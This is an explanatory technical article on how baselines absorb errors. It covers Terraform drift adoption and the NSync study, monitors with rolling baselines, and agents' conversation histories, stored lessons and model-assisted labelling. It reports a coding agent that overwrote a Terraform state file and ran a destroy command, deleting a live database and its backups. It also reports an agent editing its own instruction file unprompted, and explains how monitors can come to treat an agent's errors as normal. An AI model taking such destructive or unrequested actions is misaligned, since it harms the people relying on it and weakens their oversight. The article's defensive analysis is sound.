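The larger server reduced the delays but didn't solve the problem, because inefficient code was blocking the application. Moving back to the smaller server would have made the delays worse. This is a good reason to hold the change, which means keeping the larger server for now without making it the permanent baseline.

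The agent worked this out by combining the drift with performance measurements and a log of who had changed what. However, this is a vendor's demonstration with a single incident, and the agent's instructions already included a rule against reverting changes that were mitigating an incident.

Afterwards, without being asked, the agent reviewed its own work and edited its instruction file. It reported that the file had no guidance on linking drift to incidents and no warning about reverting changes during an incident. But Suri describes both as part of the original file, so either the post or the agent's review is wrong about what the file contained. The edits also appeared in a pull request, where a person can check them. They are worth checking because the file will guide the agent's future decisions about drift.

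### How NSync adopts changes automatically

Adopting a change by hand is tedious because someone has to find out what changed, locate the right part of the code and write an update that matches the live system. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses an agent to do this from the cloud provider's logs. The logs record all commands from every tool for changing cloud resources, including Terraform and the provider's website, because these tools all use the same underlying interface.

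1. NSync filters the log. It discards commands that only read information, failed attempts that later succeeded, and details such as timestamps.
2. A language model labels each remaining command as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. For instance, the AWS command for opening a port has a name that begins with "Authorize", but the model should label it as an update to an existing security group.
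3. NSync removes changes that didn't last, such as a server that someone created and then deleted.
4. An agent edits the Terraform code to match the changes that remain. It checks which resources still differ, reviews its own edits and tries again if necessary. It can't test an edit by applying it, because that could change the live system.

Yang and colleagues call the first three steps "intent identification", but NSync infers only what somebody changed, not why. From the shop's log, it could infer that someone opened port 8080 to all addresses, but the log contains nothing about the warehouse's crash. NSync also discards timestamps and treats users' account information as noise, although knowing who made a change and when would help a reviewer decide whether to keep it.

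The researchers tested NSync on 372 scenarios in five Terraform projects, each with between 47 and 1,930 resources. In 127 scenarios, they made a change and then rolled it back, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. They compared NSync with a general-purpose agent that had the same model and logs, plus ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| System | pass@1 | pass@3 |
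|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| NSync without its store of past lessons | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| NSync | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Pass@1 is the share of scenarios solved in a single attempt, and pass@3 is the share solved by at least one of three attempts. The pass@3 score of 0.97 is therefore relevant only if a team generates several patches and can tell which one is right. With a single attempt, about one patch in five was wrong. All the systems used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models would probably make fewer errors.

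### Wrong patches and faithful patches of wrong changes

An automatic patch can fail by misdescribing the live system. Suppose NSync writes port 8008 into the shop's code when the open port is 8080. The code and the firewall now differ, so the next plan will include closing 8080 and opening 8008. Anyone who reads the plan can see the mistake before it does harm. This protection is weaker for resources created outside Terraform, because a resource that the patch leaves out won't appear in later plans.

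A patch can also describe the live system accurately even when the change it records was a mistake. If NSync writes port 8080 into the code, the code matches the firewall and the plan shows no changes, even though the port should be closed.

NSync's accuracy score covers only the first kind of failure. The researchers count a patch as correct if Terraform, comparing the patched code with the changed system, finds nothing left to do except bring new resources under its management. The changed system, which they call the "ground truth", shows only what is running, not whether anyone should have made the change.

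In one scenario, the researchers removed authentication from part of a sports-score service, so anyone could use its notification functions. In another, they deleted the network rules that control traffic to and from part of a system. In a third, they removed a database table that the application still needed. In each case, a patch counted as correct only if it made the same change in the code. An agent that left the code alone and warned a person about the missing authentication would have failed. Many other scenarios were improvements, such as turning on encryption, and adopting those makes sense.

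Yang and colleagues acknowledge that NSync assumes the code should adopt every lasting change, and they leave it to future work to identify the ones that should be reverted. They also designed the system to steer the agent away from reverting. An ordinary Terraform plan proposes undoing any change made outside Terraform, and they found that this sometimes led the general-purpose agent to conclude that it should undo the change. They counted this as an error because the task was to update the code, but it would have been the right conclusion for the service with no authentication.

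NSync replaces the plan with a shorter report listing the resources that still differ and where to find them in the code. On the sports-score project, removing this report lowered pass@3 from 0.98 to 0.60, the largest drop from removing any one tool. Part of the benefit probably comes from the report being shorter, because a full plan can crowd other information out of the model's input.

### What NSync learns from past runs

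NSync also keeps a text file of lessons for each project, which the agent can consult when it handles later changes. Only successful runs can add to it, and the agent decides when a lesson is complete and accurate enough to record. The agent can edit or delete entries that stop working. The paper describes no human review of the file.

Most of the published entries are technical tips that are easy to verify, such as the correct name for a setting. But a run counts as a success when the code matches the live system, so a run that adopted a mistake can also count and contribute lessons. One entry advises removing a setting that controls the deletion of encryption keys from the code "if it causes drift". This may be harmless in that project, but a similar lesson about a more important setting would teach the agent to stop an alarm by deleting the baseline entry that triggers it.

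The lessons raised pass@1 from 0.76 to 0.80 overall, but in one project it fell from 0.70 to 0.65. These figures measure whether the lessons help the agent match the live system, so they can't show whether the lessons also make the agent more likely to adopt mistakes.

### When the state file is wrong

Terraform uses its state file to identify which real resources it manages, and that file can become wrong even when neither the live system nor the code has changed.

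Terraform used to recommend `terraform refresh`, a command that updates the state file without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp has since deprecated it, and HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* explains why. If the login details for a cloud provider are wrong, Terraform may find none of the resources, treat them all as deleted, and remove them from the state file. The servers keep running, but Terraform no longer has any record of them, so the next plan is likely to propose building them all again.

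With `terraform refresh`, a failed measurement can become the new baseline. HashiCorp recommends a refresh-only apply instead, which lists the differences, warns that saving them can't be undone, and requires a "yes" before doing so. This protects the state file only if somebody reads the list. Because `terraform refresh` is equivalent to a refresh-only apply with automatic approval, an agent that adds the automatic-approval option reintroduces the same risk.

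*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how a wrong state file led a coding agent, Claude Code, to destroy the live system behind Grigorev's online course platform in February 2026. He was moving another website to AWS and had decided to add it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised keeping the two separate.

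Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file, Terraform's record of the existing system, was still on the old one. When the agent ran a plan and then an apply, Terraform began to build a second copy of the system. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates.

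While the agent was working, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, since removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. This seemed reasonable to him, so he let it continue.

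The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In this incident, the agent used the wrong reference file. It needed a list of the duplicates but used an older list of the live system, which was largely accurate about the course platform. This differs from an error slowly becoming normal, because nobody had accepted a bad setting weeks earlier and no series of checks had passed it. It resembles the other cases in that an agent could change the reference that a later command relied on, and nobody checked the replacement first.

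Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault because he let the agent run the plan, apply and destroy commands, which removed the last safety check, and because he relied on backups he hadn't fully tested. He now reads every plan himself, and agents no longer run Terraform commands. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups outside Terraform with a daily test that restores one.

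Shared storage prevents the confusion that began the incident, because a new computer will use the same state file, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent with write access from overwriting that file. Keeping old versions would make an overwrite easier to reverse, and HashiCorp recommends storage that does this.

### What official guidance requires

The main US rules on configuration baselines are in a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the standards agency. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the current version in *Configuration Management (CM)*. NIST last modified that version in May 2026.

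CSF Tools' *CM-3* describes a control that requires an organisation to review each proposed change, approve or reject it with explicit consideration of security and privacy, and record the decision. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, the control covers changes to the baseline as well as unscheduled or unauthorised changes to the system. The agent's opening of port 8080 and the later code edit would therefore both need a review.

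A security review would probably question a port that is open to the whole internet, but it could easily miss a wrong refund rate.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a planned volume on using single and multiple agents, and NIST expects to complete the series in 2027. Until then, the most relevant official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

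The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write to almost any file. When someone asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. In the shop's case, such logs could be the best evidence of whether the warehouse ever used port 8080, so an agent that can change the firewall shouldn't be able to delete them.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* applies the same approach to agents' own settings, including their written instructions and safety limits. It recommends keeping approved baselines as code, requiring a documented reason and sign-off for changes to live systems, and regularly comparing development, test and live environments. The comparison could reveal the open port if the agent changed only the live firewall. Once the team adds the open port to the code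 that all three environments share, the environments will match again and the comparison will no longer reveal it.

AWS also recommends correcting unauthorised or unintended changes automatically. This is sensible for a setting that should never vary, such as the minimum TLS version. In Suri's example, automatically switching back to the smaller server would have slowed the application down again.

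### Rules for approving a change

The following rules combine this guidance with the lessons of the cases above.

- Give every emergency change an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. If nobody has justified keeping it by then, revert it. Some tools, such as the one in Git-Ape's *Drift detection*, let users mark drift as known and ignore it, which can leave a temporary change in place indefinitely.
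- Decide on each difference separately, and look up any resource that the plan shows only as an identification number.
- Before adopting a change, find evidence that the system needs it. For port 8080, check the firewall's traffic logs, or close the port briefly while someone watches the orders. The fact that the incident ended soon after the change isn't enough.
- Before reverting a change, find out whether anything now depends on it. If something does, hold the change and block applies to that resource until there is a proper fix.
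- An agent can draft the update to the code, but a person who has seen the evidence should approve it. Don't give the agent credentials that let it approve its own update or apply it.
- Treat replacing or refreshing the state file as a change to the baseline. Keep old versions, and don't allow automatic approval.
- Stop if a plan proposes creating resources that already exist or deleting ones that nobody mentioned. Check the state file and the login details before doing anything else.
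- When correcting a mistake that is already in the code, change the code first. Otherwise the next apply will bring the mistake back.

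## Setting and updating a monitor's normal range

A monitor often updates its own baseline, unlike snapshots and Terraform code, which change only when a person or an agent changes them. If each new reading adjusts the normal range, the monitor accepts every change automatically and nobody reviews it.

Suppose the online shop has an agent decide which refund requests to refuse. If it follows the shop's policy, it will refuse about 10% of requests. A monitor calculates the refusal rate each day and raises an alarm if the rate is more than 5 percentage points from the baseline.

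### Fixed, rolling and retrained baselines

With a fixed baseline, the shop measures the refusal rate over a reference period, such as the agent's first month, and keeps that figure until someone replaces it. A rolling baseline changes with every reading, usually as an average that gives more weight to recent days. A periodically retrained baseline stays the same until software recalculates it from recent data.

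According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the CloudWatch monitoring service learns a metric's daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data, and retrains if the values evolve or suddenly change. It switches to a model trained on the most recent data if that model performs better than the current one. If an agent's error lasts two weeks, the better-performing model will presumably be one that has learned the error.

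Operators want baselines to adapt because normal behaviour changes as sales grow, customers return more goods after Christmas, and developers improve the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will "eventually flag every day as anomalous", and that staff who get too many alerts ignore the real problems. It recommends building the baseline from two to four weeks of data, such as which tools an agent uses and how often it passes a case to a person, then updating it weekly for agents still in development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

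The same guidance recommends adaptive baselines for catching gradual changes that a static threshold misses. A simple rolling baseline can do the opposite.

### How a rolling baseline absorbs an error

One common rolling baseline is the exponentially weighted average. After each reading x, the monitor replaces the baseline b with

(1 − a) × b + a × x

where a is the weight of the latest reading. With a = 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading.

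Suppose the baseline refusal rate is 10%, and the agent misreads the policy and starts refusing 30% of requests. On the first day the gap is 20 points and the monitor raises an alarm. It then moves the baseline a tenth of the way to the new rate, to 12%, so the next day's gap is 18 points. After n updates the gap is 20 × 0.9^n points.

| Updates since the error began | Baseline | Gap to the wrong rate (30%) | Gap to the correct rate (10%) | Rate that would raise an alarm |
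|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0 | 0.0 | wrong |
| 3 | 15.4% | 14.6 | 5.4 | both |
| 13 | 24.9% | 5.1 | 14.9 | both |
| 14 | 25.4% | 4.6 | 15.4 | correct |
| Fully absorbed | 30.0% | 0.0 | 20.0 | correct |

The alarms stop after 14 updates, although the agent is still refusing three times as many requests as it should. By then, a return to a 10% refusal rate would raise an alarm. If someone corrects the agent after the baseline has fully adjusted to the error, the monitor raises false alarms for another 14 days.

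A gradual error may never raise an alarm. Suppose the refusal rate instead rises by 0.4 points a day, perhaps because the agent treats its own past refusals as precedents. If today's gap is g, the update closes a tenth of it and tomorrow's rise adds 0.4, so tomorrow's gap is 0.9g + 0.4. The gap grows toward 4 points, where the two effects balance, and stays just below the alarm threshold. After 60 days the agent refuses 34% of requests, which is 24 points too many, and the monitor has raised no alarm.

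In general, a steady daily rise of d settles at a gap of d/a. It never raises an alarm if d is at most a times the threshold. Changing a only trades one problem for another:

| Weight of the latest reading (a) | Days of alarms after a sudden change of 20 points | Fastest steady rise that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed baseline) | until someone acts | none |
| 0.05 | 28 | 0.25 points a day |
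| 0.1 | 14 | 0.5 points a day |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 points a day |

The middle column is the same for a mistake and for an intended change. With a slow baseline, someone has 28 days to notice an agent's mistake, but the shop also gets 28 days of false alarms when it deliberately adopts a stricter policy.

How long this takes also depends on how often the monitor updates. Fourteen updates take two weeks at one per day, but 70 minutes at one every five minutes. At the faster rate, an error that begins overnight could look normal by morning.

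Commercial monitors use more elaborate methods but involve the same choice. CloudWatch offers fast, normal and slow adaptation, and AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that faster adaptation makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. CloudWatch also models long-term trends, so its predictions might start to follow a steady rise, leaving an even smaller gap between predicted and actual values.

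Datadog, another monitoring company, compares two of its methods in a talk. After an anomaly lasting half an hour, the "basic" method widens its normal range to include such values. The "robust" method ignores the anomaly, but after an intended change it keeps raising alarms, "maybe for longer than you want". Datadog says its methods for metrics with repeating patterns can use up to six weeks of history, so that recent abnormal behaviour doesn't get too much weight. With a longer history, a lasting error takes longer to become part of the normal range, but it still does.

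### Comparing the remedies

A rolling baseline absorbs errors because it depends only on the readings. The remedies either limit how readings can change the baseline or add a second baseline that readings can't change. The table applies three of these remedies to the shop's monitor, with a = 0.1 and a threshold of 5 points.

| Method | Sudden error of 20 points | Error growing by 0.4 points a day | Intended change of 20 points |
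|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline alone | alarms for 14 days | no alarm | false alarms for 14 days |
| Frozen baseline beside it | alarms until corrected | alarms from day 13 | false alarms until someone updates the frozen copy |
| Excluding readings that raise alarms | alarms until corrected | no alarm | false alarms until someone resets the baseline |
| Limiting total movement to 5 points | alarms until corrected | alarms from day 26 | false alarms until someone moves the limit |

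**A frozen baseline** comes from a period that someone has checked, and the monitor compares each reading with both baselines. The frozen baseline becomes outdated, so slow but legitimate growth will eventually raise an alarm every day. A wider threshold for the frozen baseline helps, and at 10 points it would still catch the shop's growing error on day 26.

**Excluding readings that raise alarms** keeps a sudden error out of the baseline. Elastic's monitoring software offers a rule that continues to report anomalies but stops the matching data from updating the model. This doesn't keep out an error that grows gradually, because those readings never raise an alarm. Excluding readings is also harmful if the baseline is already wrong. If the baseline is 30% but the correct reading is 10%, the monitor would exclude every correct reading and never recover by itself.

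Exclusion rules also need testing. In the forum post *ML Kibana*, an Elastic user says they told the software not to learn from values above 10, but its typical value shifted to about 50 after a week or so, and they couldn't tell why.

CloudWatch lets operators exclude periods of temporary disturbance, such as software deployments, from training. But if a deployment introduces an error, the wrong readings will continue after the excluded period and enter the training data.

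**Limiting total movement** keeps the rolling baseline within a set distance of the last value somebody approved. With a limit of 5 points, the shop's baseline can't exceed 15%, so any refusal rate above 20% raises an alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) showed that, for one simple type of monitor, external limits on what may enter a baseline can strictly bound how far it moves. The limit has to apply to the total, because a limit of 0.4 points a day would still allow 24 points of movement in 60 days. The drawback is again false alarms, which here follow any legitimate change larger than the limit and the threshold combined.

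**Approving resets** is necessary with all three, because otherwise a legitimate change would raise alarms indefinitely. Before approving a new level, someone should find out why the readings moved. For the shop, this means comparing a sample of refused requests with the policy and checking that the measurement hasn't changed, for example because an automated judge was updated. This takes staff time, and the alarms continue until it is done. If people approve resets just to stop the alarms, the baseline will follow the readings as a rolling baseline does, only more slowly.

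A reset monitor can still learn the error from old readings. To retrain a CloudWatch model by hand, AWS advises deleting the anomaly detector and creating a new one. If the shop does this the day after correcting the agent, most of the previous two weeks' readings will contain the error, so the shop should exclude the affected period from training. Elastic's software can instead restore a copy of the model saved before the bad data, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does applying custom rules on machine learning jobs altert the ML model?*

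A rolling baseline with a frozen copy beside it is a good default for most monitors. The rolling baseline catches sudden changes and the frozen copy catches errors that build up slowly, though this setup needs an occasional review.

### When the reference period was already wrong

These remedies all need a correct starting point. Suppose the shop switches on the monitor after the agent has already begun refusing 30% of requests. The monitor treats 30% as normal and raises no alarm at that rate. A frozen copy of the baseline preserves the wrong figure, a limit on how far the baseline can move keeps it close to that figure, and excluding readings that trigger alarms keeps out the correct ones. Collecting data for four weeks instead of two only measures the wrong rate more precisely. The shop has to check some of the decisions against the policy before it uses the period as a reference.

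Sometimes performance starts falling immediately, so no good reference period exists. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with 100-turn conversations in which a language model had to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question, such as how many crates warehouse B now holds. A separate program calculated the correct answer.

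Three models each went through two versions of 30 conversations. In one version, the model received the full history, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the current turn and a correct summary of the current state, which the program supplied.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
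| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary than with the full history. In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was still only 10–14% with the full history, compared with 82–86% with the summary, so harder questions don't explain the collapse.

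An operator usually doesn't have the correct answers, so Şenol also measured signals that don't require them. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with a complete set of measurements:

| Measure | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Coherence: the steps of an answer don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: repeated answers to the same question agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
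| Stability: repeated answers use similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence fell only slightly and stability rose. This makes sense if the model keeps using a wrong stock figure, because it can reason from that figure without contradicting itself and reach the same result each time. A monitor that checks for drops in stability would have recorded an improvement.

Şenol then applied five standard methods for detecting changes in a series of readings, and none gave a reliable warning across the models. The main version of the monitor averaged over 20 turns and couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, long after the collapse. A faster monitor wouldn't have solved this, because even the constant-difficulty conversations that were supposed to define normal behaviour began to collapse in the first few turns.

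A single conversation also provides little data. Suppose a monitor averages the accuracy of m conversations over W turns. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest drop it can detect is approximately

(1.64 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with 18. Checking repeatedly, as a monitor does, requires a stricter threshold, and the figures rise to 38, 15 and 9. In simulations of the actual detectors, a single conversation needed a drop of about 50 points. Operators should therefore combine readings from many conversations, although this still requires a sound reference period and a signal that follows accuracy.

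The three models are older and smaller than current ones, and the tasks were all of one kind. Even the hard questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B. The summary was shorter, left out the model's earlier answers and supplied the correct state, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from the model relying on its own answers.

### An agent's earlier answers as its reference

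If an agent says at turn 7 that a warehouse holds 30 crates when it holds 40, the easiest way to answer the next question is to start from 30. The earlier answer then works like a baseline, although nobody decided to accept it.

Şenol tested this more directly by giving each model the details of 48 maths problems one message at a time. Both versions of each conversation had the same user messages, but only one kept the model's replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success on the final question from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

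*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a long history. The researchers asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Very large models handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained errors.

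However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason before answering, so they may be much less vulnerable than the models Şenol tested, at least when they can work out the answer again from the original information.

Errors can also carry over in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model reused a setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug because the setting was wrong for the new method. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed.

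In one study of real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made the replies much worse. Another model, GPT-5, judged the quality of the replies.

Summaries reduce the amount of old material an agent can copy, but they can still contain a wrong number. When a task has a definite state, such as stock levels or money already refunded, keeping that state in a database and sending the current values with each request is safer. In Şenol's tests, this also shortened the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

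### Lessons that agents store

An error in a conversation can disappear when the conversation ends, unless the agent saves it. Many agents write down lessons from completed tasks and read them before starting new ones. These notes change what the agents do without any training on their own outputs.

The agent that opened port 8080 might save the lesson "if warehouse orders stop, open port 8080", because orders resumed afterwards. A record that the task succeeded doesn't show which action was responsible. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several studies that observe or argue that errors, noise and luck can enter the memories agents write for themselves.

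Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with stored lessons after solving it in all three attempts without them. A language model compared the runs and attributed 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson itself was wrong in 20% of all cases. In most of the other failures attributed to a lesson, the agent applied a valid lesson in the wrong situation or misused it. According to one wrong lesson, a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run it came from contradicted this. The remaining 48% of failures showed no link to memory, and some were probably due to chance.

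Besides its experiment with planted errors, *MemDoctor* studied 394 failures that arose naturally in an assistant with a small model and traced each to the step where it began. In 28% of them, the assistant had written or updated a record incorrectly. In another 34%, it had failed to find the right record or other records had misled it.

Some agents also keep rewriting their lessons as they gain experience, so their memory behaves like a rolling baseline, with each version building on the last, including its mistakes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round. When it wrote them from all the solutions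 at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop in accuracy.

The researchers also let newer models manage their own memory over 400 steps of similar puzzles:

| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
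| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first and then became less useful. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without memory. Stopping at the best result would have avoided the decline, but an operator can only recognise that point by regularly testing the agent on problems with known answers.

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence, because the agent has already completed tasks using it. Wang and colleagues point out that the records of those tasks remain and can lead the agent to write the same lesson again. They compared storing lessons with a method that keeps only the task records, writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. Discarding the guidance raised the success rate in all four comparisons, from 27% to 55% in one and from 93% to 96% in another. The agent can still pick up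 a mistake from the old records, but it has to infer it again for each task.

Original records play a similar role to a monitor's frozen baseline, because later rewriting doesn't change them. But they keep growing and take a long time to read. Lee and colleagues therefore give the agent short lessons with links to the runs they came from, and tell it to check those runs when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task. Compared with the same lessons without links, this raised average performance from 87.0 to 90.2 out of 100. On tasks the agent could usually solve without memory, failures fell from 6.5% to 4.5%.

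An agent's memory should therefore keep the original record of each run, and any rewrite of the lessons should start from those records instead of the previous version. The shop's agent could then look up its record of the night of the outage before opening port 8080 again. If it includes the warehouse software's logs, the agent can see that the software had crashed and restarted.

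## Building labelled data with a model in the loop

Labels that a model helps to write can affect every model later trained or tested on them, whereas an agent's stored lessons mainly affect that agent's own later work.

Suppose the online shop wants a model to sort refund requests into "opened" goods, which earn a 90% refund, and "faulty" goods, which earn a full one. It has thousands of old requests and needs labels for them. The usual process is a loop:

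1. A model proposes a label for each request.
2. People review the proposals and change any they think are wrong.
3. The accepted labels go into a training set and a smaller test set.
4. The shop trains new models and scores each one by how often it matches the labels in the test set.
5. The model with the best score proposes labels for the next batch.

One customer wrote, "I opened the box and the zip broke straight away." The model proposes the label "opened", and a busy reviewer accepts it. If the request goes into the test set with that label, any later model that correctly answers "faulty" will be marked wrong.

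### How suggestions change the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much reviewers' labels shift towards a model's suggestions. They hired 410 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions. Others saw a model's labels as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form. The table gives the results for the 200 New York quotes with suggestions from GPT-4.

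| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score (F1) against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the people's labels had moved towards them. The content of the dataset also changed, with the theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. Reviewers took longer with suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

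These themes are a matter of interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers instead. In the study, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without applying the written rules for which figures count. The shop's zip is this kind of error, because the reviewer has to know the rule that a fault matters more than an opened box.

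People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of people had no clear effect. When people had to type in the right figure to reject one, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall.

Part of the effect comes from seeing any earlier answer, whoever gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work already scored 5 out of 10. The page showed which answers were right, so the fair score was easy to work out. When the fair score was 8, teachers who believed a colleague had given the 5 were off by about 1.4 points on average, and those who believed an AI had given it were off by about 0.3 points more. When the fair score was 2, the supposed source made no clear difference.

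Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The influence can also continue after the suggestions stop. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people with the advice made errors 32–35% of the time, compared with 4% for people without it. In a second phase without the AI, the error rate on these patterns was 24% for people who had received the advice with no warning about AI mistakes, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for people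 who had never had the advice.

Two studies found that model suggestions did not harm agreement between annotators. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful images and text, annotators labelled 500 items without the model hints they normally saw. Their agreement hardly changed, with a kappa of 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that suggestions made video annotators more consistent without moving them away from the consensus. Neither result shows that the labels were right, because annotators who are all misled by the same suggestion will still agree with each other.

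Like checks that share a baseline, reviewers who see the same suggestion can all miss the same error. Suppose 80% of the proposed labels are right, and the shop assumes that a reviewer approves a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Each approval then triples the odds that the label is right, and after three approvals the shop calculates a 99% chance that it is. If a wrong suggestion convinces all three reviewers as readily as a right one would, the true figure is still 80%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that a system which treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also worked out when asking someone for a new label gives the system more information than asking for another approval. The shop can get a new label by showing the request to a new person without the proposed label.

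### Cases that never receive an outcome

Some labels come from events instead of reviewers. A bank can label a loan "repaid" or "defaulted" once the outcome is known. But as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Researchers call these selective labels because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label.

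Suppose a model accepts 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 570 of them repay. According to the bank's records, the model was right 95% of the time. If 200 of the 400 declined applicants would also have repaid, the model was right in 770 of the 1,000 cases, or 77%. Every label in the records is correct, but the records leave out the people the model wrongly declined.

Retraining on these records can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme example. In it, 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and everyone would repay. The model gives group A a score of −θ and group B a score of θ, and it accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. Training can set θ anywhere from zero to some maximum.

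If the lender could see everyone's outcome, training would set θ to zero and the model would accept everybody. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, only group B receives loans. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The model now rejects group A as strongly as θ allows, although nobody in group A has ever failed to repay.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with this problem, including medical testing, hiring, child welfare, financial audits and content moderation. It could also affect the shop. If an agent refuses a refund because it doubts that the goods are faulty, the customer may never send them back, so nobody will inspect them.

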